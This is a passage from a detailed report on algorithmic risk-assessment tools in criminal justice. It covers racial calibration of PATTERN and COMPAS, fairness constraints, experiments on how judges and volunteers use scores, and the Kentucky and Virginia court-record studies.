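| Asian | 582 | 28% | 26% | 12% | 37% | 67% | −9.3 |

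A negative number in the last column means that the scale overpredicts reoffending for that group relative to white men. The raw counts show the same pattern for Black men. Among men rated medium, 63% of white men and 55% of Black men reoffended, and among those rated high, 80% of white men and 76% of Black men did. The scale underpredicts reoffending for Native American men relative to white men. Among Native American men rated low, 56% reoffended, about the same share as among Black men rated medium. Canada's Supreme Court considered a related concern about Indigenous prisoners in *Ewert v. Canada*.

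The women's general scale has the same pattern. At the same score, the chance of reoffending was 7.9 points lower for Black women than for white women and 4.4 points lower for Hispanic women, but 11.1 points higher for Native American women. The gap for Black women was 6.9 points among women released a year earlier.

PATTERN's 22-point gap in false positive rates between Black and white men is about as large as the COMPAS gap, but base rates explain much less of it. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR as white men, their false positive rate would be 25%, only six percentage points above white men's 19%. Some of the remaining gap would persist even with a well-calibrated scale, because a single cut-off identifies a larger share of reoffenders in a group with more high scores. But Black men's lower PPV reflects scores that are too high for them. Based on how much the odds of reoffending change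 with each point on the scale, their scores are about six points too high, as much as a man can take off by completing two or three courses.

A false positive gap alone does not establish whether a scale overpredicts or underpredicts for a group. The violence scale wrongly flagged 47% of Black men and 29% of white men, yet it underpredicted for Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score. The two standards conflict on this scale because raising Black men's scores would improve calibration but widen the false positive gap, whereas lowering their scores on the general scale would improve calibration and narrow the gap.

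### Objections and the Justice Department's response

Civil-rights groups object first to what PATTERN predicts. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), Marissa Gerchick and Brandon Buskey of the American Civil Liberties Union argue that arrest is a racially biased stand-in for crime. They also object to counting people sent back to prison for technical violations of supervision. They asked the department to count only convictions for new crimes. Failing that, they asked it to exclude returns for technical violations and minor offences, since it should already know why each person came back.

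If police arrest Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, Black men's true rate of reoffending is lower than the recorded 50%, and the general scale overpredicts their reoffending by more than the 6.6 points in the table. The apparent underprediction on the violence scale would then shrink and might disappear.

According to Gerchick and Buskey, the department said in 2020 that it kept counting arrests because it lacked conviction data and because other federal agencies used similar measures, which made comparison easier. The lack of data is a real obstacle to counting convictions, but it doesn't address the proposal about technical violations.

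The National Institute of Justice reports that developers removed two items before PATTERN's 2020 launch, age at first arrest or conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to prison, because commenters believed they worsened racial disparities. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs on the general scales, which reduced the racial difference in categories. In 2023 a statistician, Greg Ridgeway, joined the review team to look for further remedies. The National Institute of Justice calls the differences at the same score its leading concern about PATTERN.

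PATTERN's reviewers also point out that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. This is a good answer to a demand for equal error rates but a poor one to overprediction, because developers can still calibrate a score for every group, whatever their base rates. Calibrating one scale for five groups is hard because the direct fix is to adjust points by race, and American courts treat official use of race with great suspicion. PATTERN already adjusts for sex by using separate scales for men and women.

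### Dropping race-linked inputs

Developers almost never use race as an input now, so the debate is about items that differ between racial groups. At their last assessment, Black men averaged 42.8 points on PATTERN's general scale and white men 29.8. Applying the points table to the published records shows that criminal history accounts for about 6.6 points of this 13-point gap and age for about 4.1. Only 12% of Black men were in the lowest band for criminal history, compared with 33% of white men, and 21% of Black men were under 30, compared with 10% of white men.

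The case for dropping criminal history is that it records past policing as well as past conduct. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites survey data in which Black people made up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. The same objection applies to OxRec's inputs on neighbourhood and income.

The argument against removing criminal history from risk tools is that it strongly predicts reoffending in every group. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied the federal probation tool in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016) and traced about two-thirds of the racial difference in its scores to criminal history. They found little evidence that the same score meant different things for Black and white people, and noted that sentencing guidelines already count the same record. A tool without criminal history would also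 rely more on age, which itself raises Black men's scores.

PATTERN's figures favour giving criminal history less weight over keeping it unchanged or removing it. A scale that overpredicts for Black men may be giving too much weight to something on which they score high, most likely criminal history. Reducing its points, or ignoring old and minor convictions, might correct part of the error without discarding the information. The published reviews do not test this. A smaller weight could also worsen the scale's underprediction for Native American men, so a developer would have to check each group.

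### Whether any prediction carries inequality forward

The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that changing inputs or equalising error rates does not address the source of the problem, which is that every prediction projects the past into the future. If police arrested Black people at higher rates in the past, any accurate predictor of arrest, whether a regression or a judge's hunch, will forecast higher rates for Black people. Mayson concludes that replacing tools with unaided judgement would only make the inequality harder to see. She would rather have officials respond to high risk with support than with detention.

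The PATTERN results support part of this argument. Groups with more recorded arrests do get more flags, even where the score is roughly right. But the size of the inequality in the scores also depends on the tool's design. Black men and white men with the same score did not reoffend at the same rate, and the attorney general reduced the difference in risk categories by moving a cut-off.

Some evidence supports Mayson's claim about unaided judgement. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), paid people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants that did not mention race. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS. They wrongly flagged 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS on the same cases. However, the participants were not judges,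 and no defendant's liberty depended on their answers.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that algorithms can amplify inequality as well as pass it on. In the COMPAS file, Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating. The researchers trained a standard regression on that file, and the ratio rose to 2.7 in its predictions. They infer that COMPAS probably also amplifies inequality in the data it learned from. But the file contains COMPAS's own ratings, not later arrests, so the experiment shows that a copy of COMPAS was more unequal than COMPAS. It does not directly compare COMPAS with the police records or judges' decisions that came before it.

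### The cost of equal error rates

Many researchers hold that fairness constraints make predictions worse and so endanger the public. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, estimated that equalising false positive rates in Broward County while detaining the same number of people would have increased violent crime by about 7%. Judges would have had to release some higher-risk defendants and detain some lower-risk ones instead.

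Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that such estimates overstate the loss from making a tool fairer, for two reasons. Developers can usually find several models of similar accuracy, some less discriminatory than others, as with the Catalan points lists. The estimates also measure accuracy against arrests, and if the arrests are biased, a model that matches them less closely may predict crime more accurately.

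They tested two constraints on Broward County records that show who reoffended within two years. Demographic parity requires the tool to rate the same share of each group low risk. Equalised odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. The table gives their counts for 621 Black people, of whom 262 reoffended, and 623 others, of whom 179 did. It lists each constrained model after the unconstrained model from the same run.

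| Model | Black people wrongly flagged | Black reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Other reoffenders missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, first run | 63 | 107 | 27 | 124 | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 2 | 250 | 1 | 171 | 66% |
| Unconstrained, second run | 96 | 62 | 45 | 89 | 77% |
| Equalised odds | 27 | 133 | 12 | 128 | 76% |

The demographic parity model achieved equality by rating about 98% of each group low risk. It flagged 12 of the 262 Black people who reoffended. Flagging nobody would have been right 65% of the time, so this model gives a prison almost no information, however biased the arrests are.

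The equalised-odds result supports the claim better. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The constrained model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who reoffended. It still wrongly flagged 8% of Black people who did not reoffend, compared with 3% of others who did not. Much of the improvement came from flagging fewer people in both groups, which a developer could also do by raising the cut-off.

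Whether missing those 110 reoffenders does real harm depends on how far arrests misrepresent crime, which differs by offence. For drug offences, surveys of drug use give strong evidence that arrests are biased. For serious violence short of homicide, Allen Beck of the Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests with victims' descriptions of offenders in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) and found that police had arrested Black and white people in proportion to their involvement. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument is therefore more persuasive for scores that count any arrest, like PATTERN's general scale, than for violence scales.

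### Risk of crime or mainly youth

A score may also predict the wrong thing. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tested whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts two things it should not measure, whether a defendant is under 25 and whether the defendant is Black. The AUCs differed little, at 0.702 for rearrest, 0.690 for being under 25 and 0.679 for being Black.

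Coston's formal test first converts the COMPAS score into the best available probability for each of the three outcomes. It then measures how far each probability was from the truth for every person and checks whether the errors for rearrest are reliably smaller than those for the other two outcomes. COMPAS failed the test by a wide margin for age and narrowly for race, where the p-value was 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive and does not prove that COMPAS merely identifies young people.

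The age result is weaker than it looks because only about 22% of the Broward County defendants were under 25, and rare outcomes are easier to predict with small errors. Ignoring the scores and giving every defendant a 22% chance of being under 25 would produce an average squared error of 0.17. Giving every defendant a 45% chance of rearrest would produce an error of 0.25. Converting the scores separately for each outcome does not remove this difference. The comparison with race is fairer because about half the defendants were Black.

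Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018) that age accounts for about 60% of COMPAS's violence score. Young people do reoffend more often, so the weight on age is not a prediction error. But courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency, while the score counts it against the defendant, and a judge who sees only "high risk" may not realise that the rating is largely because of age.

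Age has less influence on PATTERN's general scale for men, where criminal history can add more points. A man under 26 with no other points is rated low, five points short of medium. A few recent misconduct reports would move him up to medium, while a man over 60 with the same reports would stay at or near the bottom of the low category.

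## Controlled experiments on people who are given a score

The audits of COMPAS and PATTERN compared scores with what people later did. But an official usually reads the score before deciding, and may follow, ignore or misread it. To find out what a score changes, researchers randomly choose which decision-makers see it and compare the results.

Controlled experiments can make three comparisons, between the person alone, the tool alone and the person with the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that the result of one comparison does not determine the others. A tool may predict better than a judge and still not improve the judge's decisions if the judge disregards it. Most of these experiments used online volunteers, but researchers ran one on real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

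### Untrained people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid compared unaided online participants with the COMPAS tool alone. Each of the 400 participants read descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, which gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%.

The task was easier than a judge's in two ways. The descriptions contained only facts that help predict reoffending, and participants learned after every answer whether they were right. Judges and parole boards learn this late or never. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people, told only some of them the outcomes, and added cases in which reoffending was rarer. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the two sets of COMPAS cases.

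| Outcome | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference to predictions of the outcome Dressel and Farid had used, but a large difference to predictions of violent rearrest. People overestimate rare risks, and these participants did so even though the researchers had told them the base rate. With feedback, they learned to guess lower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the good performance of Dressel and Farid's volunteers to feedback, but the repeat study suggests that the base rate mattered more. When about half of all defendants are rearrested, overestimating risk reduces accuracy only slightly.

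COMPAS's 89% is not impressive either, since a rule that predicted no violence at all would have matched it. Ranking prisoners by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues gave participants ten extra facts, on subjects such as work and drinking, about one set of prisoners scored with the Level of Service Inventory. The half whom participants thought riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with 50% by chance. The riskiest half according to the Inventory included 74%, and the riskiest half according to a regression on the same facts included 80%. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly improved the participants'.

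If people and tools make different mistakes, combining their predictions might work better than using either alone. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) tested this on Dressel and Farid's data. People and COMPAS made mistakes on different defendants, but combining their predictions brought no significant improvement.

### Showing volunteers the score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, made all three comparisons. Each of their 554 online participants estimated how likely 25 defendants were to be arrested or miss a court date before trial. A control group saw a short profile of each defendant that included race. A treatment group also saw a score from a tool with an AUC of 0.67, which the researchers had built to resemble those in US courts. Each prediction earned 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated probability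 and the outcome (1 for an arrest or missed court date, 0 for neither), so a 30% estimate for a defendant who was then arrested earned 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but participants would have done better by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw it beat it over their 25 cases. Participants also could not tell when to depart from it. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. These participants lacked the skill needed to check a score, yet officials often defend risk tools on the ground that a person checks each one.

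Green and Chen also measured how far a score moved people. If c is the average prediction without the score, t the average with it and r the score itself, the score's influence is

(t − c) / (r − c)

so that 0 means participants ignored the score and 1 means they copied it. When the score was lower than participants' own estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for Black and white defendants alike. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants who would have said 40% and saw a score of 50% would thus have moved to about 47% for a Black defendant and 45% for a white one. The effect on any one case was small. The score raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

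Participants who saw the score also went above it more often for Black defendants, in 30% of predictions compared with 22%. Once Green and Chen accounted for criminal record and other facts, race did not predict these increases. Participants were adding weight to earlier arrests and missed court dates that the score had already counted. An official who reads both a file and a score could easily do the same.

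Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that volunteers in a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This does not contradict Green and Chen, because volunteers who already agreed with the advice had nothing to change, and Green and Chen's participants saw the score before giving any answer. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that participants rated a tool as more useful and more accurate when its errors resembled human errors, although such a tool is poorly placed to correct its users.

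Green and Chen found little automation bias, which is excessive trust in automated advice. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy, ten said they simply followed the score, nine said they ignored it, and most said they combined it with their own judgement. The ten who followed it earned the most.

### Professionals and judges

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested 68 specialists and 541 online participants to see whether professionals respond differently from untrained volunteers. The specialists were data scientists, criminology students and professionals from the Catalan justice department, including staff who use RisCanvi. All participants predicted violent reoffending for 11 prisoners from the facts RisCanvi records. Most then saw an algorithm's prediction and could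 revise their own.

After seeing the algorithm's advice, the criminology students and justice professionals revised 37% of their predictions, online participants 26% and data scientists 13%. Knowledge of prisons therefore did not make people resist the algorithm, although the specialists' initial predictions were also further from the algorithm's, which left more room to revise them. The specialists' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 with the advice.

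That gain is probably overstated. Only three of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, so each participant's AUC is based on just 24 pairings of a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The specialists also had no control group. In one online round, people who knew that advice was coming had an AUC of 0.58 on their first answers and 0.67 on their revised ones. But participants who never received advice had an AUC of 0.65, which reduces the apparent gain from nine points to two. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expect help may try less hard at first.

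The professionals wanted to keep the power to overrule the algorithm. In group discussions, some said that when they fill in RisCanvi's items, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a low rating on another so that the total matches what they think is appropriate for the prisoner. These adjustments would not appear in a count of overrides. Even when staff override a score openly, the original score may still have influence. Singh and Castillo cite reports that Catalan prosecutors have opposed parole by quoting high RisCanvi scores that staff had already lowered, with reasons.

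In 2020, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan published one of the few experiments on judges. The judges read about a hypothetical defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and only some received risk-assessment information. That information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. This may be because judges treat hardship as a reason for mercy when they think about blame, but as a warning sign when they think about risk. This effect doesn't depend on the tool's accuracy, so a validation study would not detect it.

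### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment on real arrestees. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, though researchers in New York and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. At a first hearing in Dane County, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to be released.

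A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the score for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group because they did not know the next number. The printout showed two scores on a six-point scale, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, and a flag for the risk of violent crime. It also listed the criminal history and age used to calculate them and recommended a signature bond or cash bail. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the arrest or about the person's job, family and time in the area.

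The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people arrested in its first year, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The table draws on counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
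| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

When the judge did not see the tool's printout, the decision still matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges with a printout followed the tool. The printout changed the match rate by 5.6 percentage points. It led the judge towards cash bail for some people and away from it for others in nearly equal numbers, so the overall share facing cash bail hardly changed.

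The printout did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crime or violent crime, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white arrestees separately. Imai and colleagues found hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. In their raw counts, the change for women occurred entirely among non-white women. Without the printout, 17 of 81 non-white women faced cash bail, compared with 6 of 73 with it. Among white women, the share was 21% in both groups. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

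### Comparing the judge, the tool and both together

An error here means either a signature bond for someone who then offends or misses court, or cash bail for someone who would have done neither. As in the follow-up studies, nobody can see what the people who faced cash bail would otherwise have done, but randomisation gets round this problem.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it, and gives signature bonds to 750 people each time. Without the score, 200 of the 750 offend and 550 do not. With it, 180 offend and 570 do not, so she has missed 20 fewer offenders. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. With the score, 20 more of those people received one, so 20 fewer faced needless cash bail. The score has prevented 40 errors, although the total number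 of errors in each group remains unknown.

The argument assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, so it fails if people behave differently because they know their score. The Associated Press (2019) reported that at one hearing during the trial, the presiding official called the decision close, ordered a signature bond and said aloud that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Such remarks weaken the assumption, but they would distort the results only if they changed how people behaved afterwards.

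The tool never made a decision alone, but the researchers knew what it had recommended in every case. In the group without printouts, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour shows whether the tool's caution was justified. The researchers could not observe how 89 others would have behaved on a signature bond, because the judge required cash although the tool recommended a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest possible difference in errors between the tool and the judge, and used data from both groups to narrow the range.

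Even allowing for that uncertainty, the tool alone would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the judge alone, especially on non-white arrestees, and it did not reliably miss fewer offenders. The judge alone did better even if a missed violent crime counts as nearly three times as bad as a needless cash bail. The researchers tried relative weights from a hundredth to a hundred and found none at which the tool was clearly better. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge.

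This reverses Green and Chen's result, in which volunteers did worse than their tool. Part of the difference may be that the volunteers had only the facts in the score plus race and sex, while the Dane County judge could also read about the incident and hear from lawyers. The cut-off matters too. The Dane County tool's recommendation combines the scores with the county's tolerance for risk, so the county could have made it more lenient without changing the scores.

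The trial may understate the effect of giving a judge a score. The judge saw printouts in about half the cases and could have learned from them which facts mattered, then used that knowledge in the other half, which would shrink the measured effect. And 1,891 cases from one county are too few to rule out small improvements. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported to the county on the completed trial in January 2024. The county had already announced, in a memo by its policy manager (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), that there would be printouts for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, seven months before the trial team's first interim report.

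The result from these hearings is hard to apply to prison decisions. A bail judge hears from both sides and can ignore the recommendation. A federal prisoner whom PATTERN rates medium or high cannot use his time credits without a warden's approval, which is closer to the tool deciding alone than to a judge considering its recommendation. In Dane County, the tool alone was harsher than judges with or without it, but it was a different tool with a different cut-off, and nobody has run the same comparison on PATTERN.

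## Court records before and after risk tools were adopted

The Dane County trial covered bail hearings in one county. Kentucky and Virginia each introduced risk scores across the whole state at once, so researchers have had to estimate the effects from court records. Both legislatures wanted fewer low-risk people behind bars, and both left the final decision to judges. Neither state achieved a lasting fall in incarceration.

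### Inferring effects without an experiment

The simplest way to measure a tool's effect is to compare decisions before and after a state adopts it. But police practice, crime and the law may change at the same time, so researchers also measure the change in a group that the tool did not affect, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of eligible defendants whom judges send to prison falls from 60% to 50%, while the share among ineligible defendants falls from 40% to 37%. The estimated effect is the 10-point fall minus the 3-point fall, or a reduction of 7 percentage points. This method works only if the share sent to prison would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool.

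Researchers can also compare defendants just above and below a cut-off in the score. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, so if the recommendation changes between those scores and judges' decisions change sharply there too, the recommendation is the likely cause. The result applies only to borderline cases, and it is misleading if anything else changes at the same score.

Researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but random assignment of cases to judges helps. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because their cases are alike on average, researchers can have a model choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to detain, then compare the remaining 80, whose outcomes are known, with the strict judge's 80. If 12 of the model's 80 miss court and 16 of the strict judge's 80 do,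 the model has done better while detaining the same number.

### Kentucky's default of release

Kentucky has scored defendants since the 1970s. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version in use in 2011, which had 12 items worth up to 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges learned only the category, not the score.

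From June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk category and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, about 90% of all cases. The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100% if judges had always followed the default. The rate rose to 67%, then fell below 63% within a couple of years.

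Kentucky judges usually overrode the default. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, though some judges did so for more than 70% and others for almost none. In Harris County, Texas, according to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that local judges also departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

Following the default also did not always free someone from jail, because many defendants would otherwise have paid bail and gotten out. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, yet 63% got out, so roughly half of those who got out must have paid. Dropping bail for such defendants saves their families money.

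Stevenson's article on the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found no offsetting improvement in safety, as neither missed court dates nor crime before trial fell. A comparison over time cannot show why the rise in releases faded, but the timing is consistent with judges returning to old habits.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Kentucky's judges could already see each defendant's risk category before the June 2011 law, which changed the recommendations but not the scoring method. Alex Albright used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions. Compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to get bail without money, an increase of about 50%.

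Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off. After the law, those just below it were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law the gap was 6.1 points, partly because the two groups carried different labels. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives a simple estimate of the recommendation's effect, 7.6 points.

That estimate is too high if some judges ignored the risk categories until the law required judges to consider them. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 after, which implies that judges were already using the categories in about 81% of cases (6.7/8.3). If they had used them in every case, the earlier gap at the high-risk line would have been 7.5 points instead of 6.1, leaving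 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation. Albright's 2025 revision puts the effect at 30–40% for borderline cases.

A separate test used people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk without a tool. Judges had already set no money bail for 66% of them, and that share still rose by 14 to 15 points. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the legislature's recommended default can share the blame with the legislature.

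### The same score for Black and white defendants

Before the law took effect, Kentucky judges set no money bail for about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Those figures imply that judges still overrode the recommendation of no money bail for roughly half of the white defendants and six in ten of the Black defendants who qualified for it. A racial gap appeared at every score below the high-risk line, where none had consistently existed before, but not above it.

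Black defendants also had higher scores on average. If judges had followed the recommendations exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. They were actually 9.3 points less likely, so most of the gap came from judges departing from the recommendations.

Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Albright (2024) instead attributed most of the racial gap to differences between judges. When the analysis allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation, compared with an average response of about 15 points.

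Black defendants make up less than 5% of the caseload in more than half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30% in a handful. Judges in counties with larger Black caseloads were more likely to ignore the recommendation for everyone, so Black defendants were more likely to face such a judge. Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but this motive cannot be confirmed from the court records. Auditing each judge separately would have missed most of this inequality, because it arose from where people were arrested.

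### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and needed to offset the longer terms that violent offenders would serve. According to *Assessing Risk*, it adopted risk assessment to reduce the use of prison for nonviolent offenders. The sentencing commission designed a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders, and courts used it statewide from the 2003 fiscal year. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and whose sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The tool recommended diversion for people with low scores, meaning probation or another community sentence, or a shorter jail term in place of prison.

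In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that the score influenced judges. In their 2019 working paper, people who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Across all eligible defendants, though, little changed. The table shows the difference-in-differences estimates from the study's 2023 appendix, which compares about 64,600 eligible and ineligible cases from 2001 to 2004. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

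| Outcome | Before adoption | Estimated effect of the tool | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | – | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

The two results are compatible because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the changes cancelled out. If the score had helped judges put the right people in prison, reoffending should have fallen, but the estimates rule out all but a tiny fall. Judges also used the score less over time.

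The score was a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58, near the bottom of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac trained on many more facts, including race, reached only 0.59. They attribute the low figures to the narrow group that Virginia scored, since ranking people is harder when they have all committed similar minor offences.

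### Who received a different sentence from the one the score suggested

The median Virginia judge diverted about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and individual judges' rates ranged from around 20% to almost 70%. The Stevenson and Doleac appendix compares people with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The percentages below are converted from its regression results.

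| Group | Sentence compared with otherwise similar people |
|---|---|
| Young defendants | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Married defendants | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed defendants | 7% shorter |
| Black defendants | 13% longer |

As with COMPAS, being young raised a defendant's risk score, but courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge could therefore agree with the tool's prediction and still reject its recommendation. Use of the tool increased the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, both relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool's recommendations, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

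Racial differences are harder to explain as a matter of principle. In Kentucky, most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. In Virginia, it remained when Black and white defendants faced the same judge, although the judge may have known facts that the records omit. The tool did not measurably change racial gaps across the state, because Virginia's judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The gap widened in the courts where judges relied on the score most. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with high scores.

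Some judges had practical reasons for ignoring the recommendation. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, relays reports that some had received no training in the tool and that others had no diversion programme to send people to.

Virginia lawmakers wanted a second tool to lengthen sentences for high-risk sex offenders, and the guidelines allowed its score to raise a sentence but never to lower it. Sentences just above a cut-off were 34% longer than those just below it. Yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after courts began using the tool. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score may have made judges feel politically safer being lenient, much as Kentucky's recommendation did.

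### Large gains in simulation

Simulations had predicted much larger gains. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and used the differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the model had made the decisions. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the results, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. These are alternatives, since a court can use a better ranking of defendants either to reduce crime or to detain fewer people. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. Racial disparities also shrank in the simulations.

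The judges' main fault was inconsistency. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people arrested for minor offenses and detaining low-risk people accused of serious ones. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, because it applied their usual practices consistently.

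Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same cases in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's only where those errors occurred was a clear improvement, while replacing every decision was an improvement only under some views of how bad needless detention is.

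Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied judges who already had a tool and could override it. The 2023 working-paper version found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the tool.

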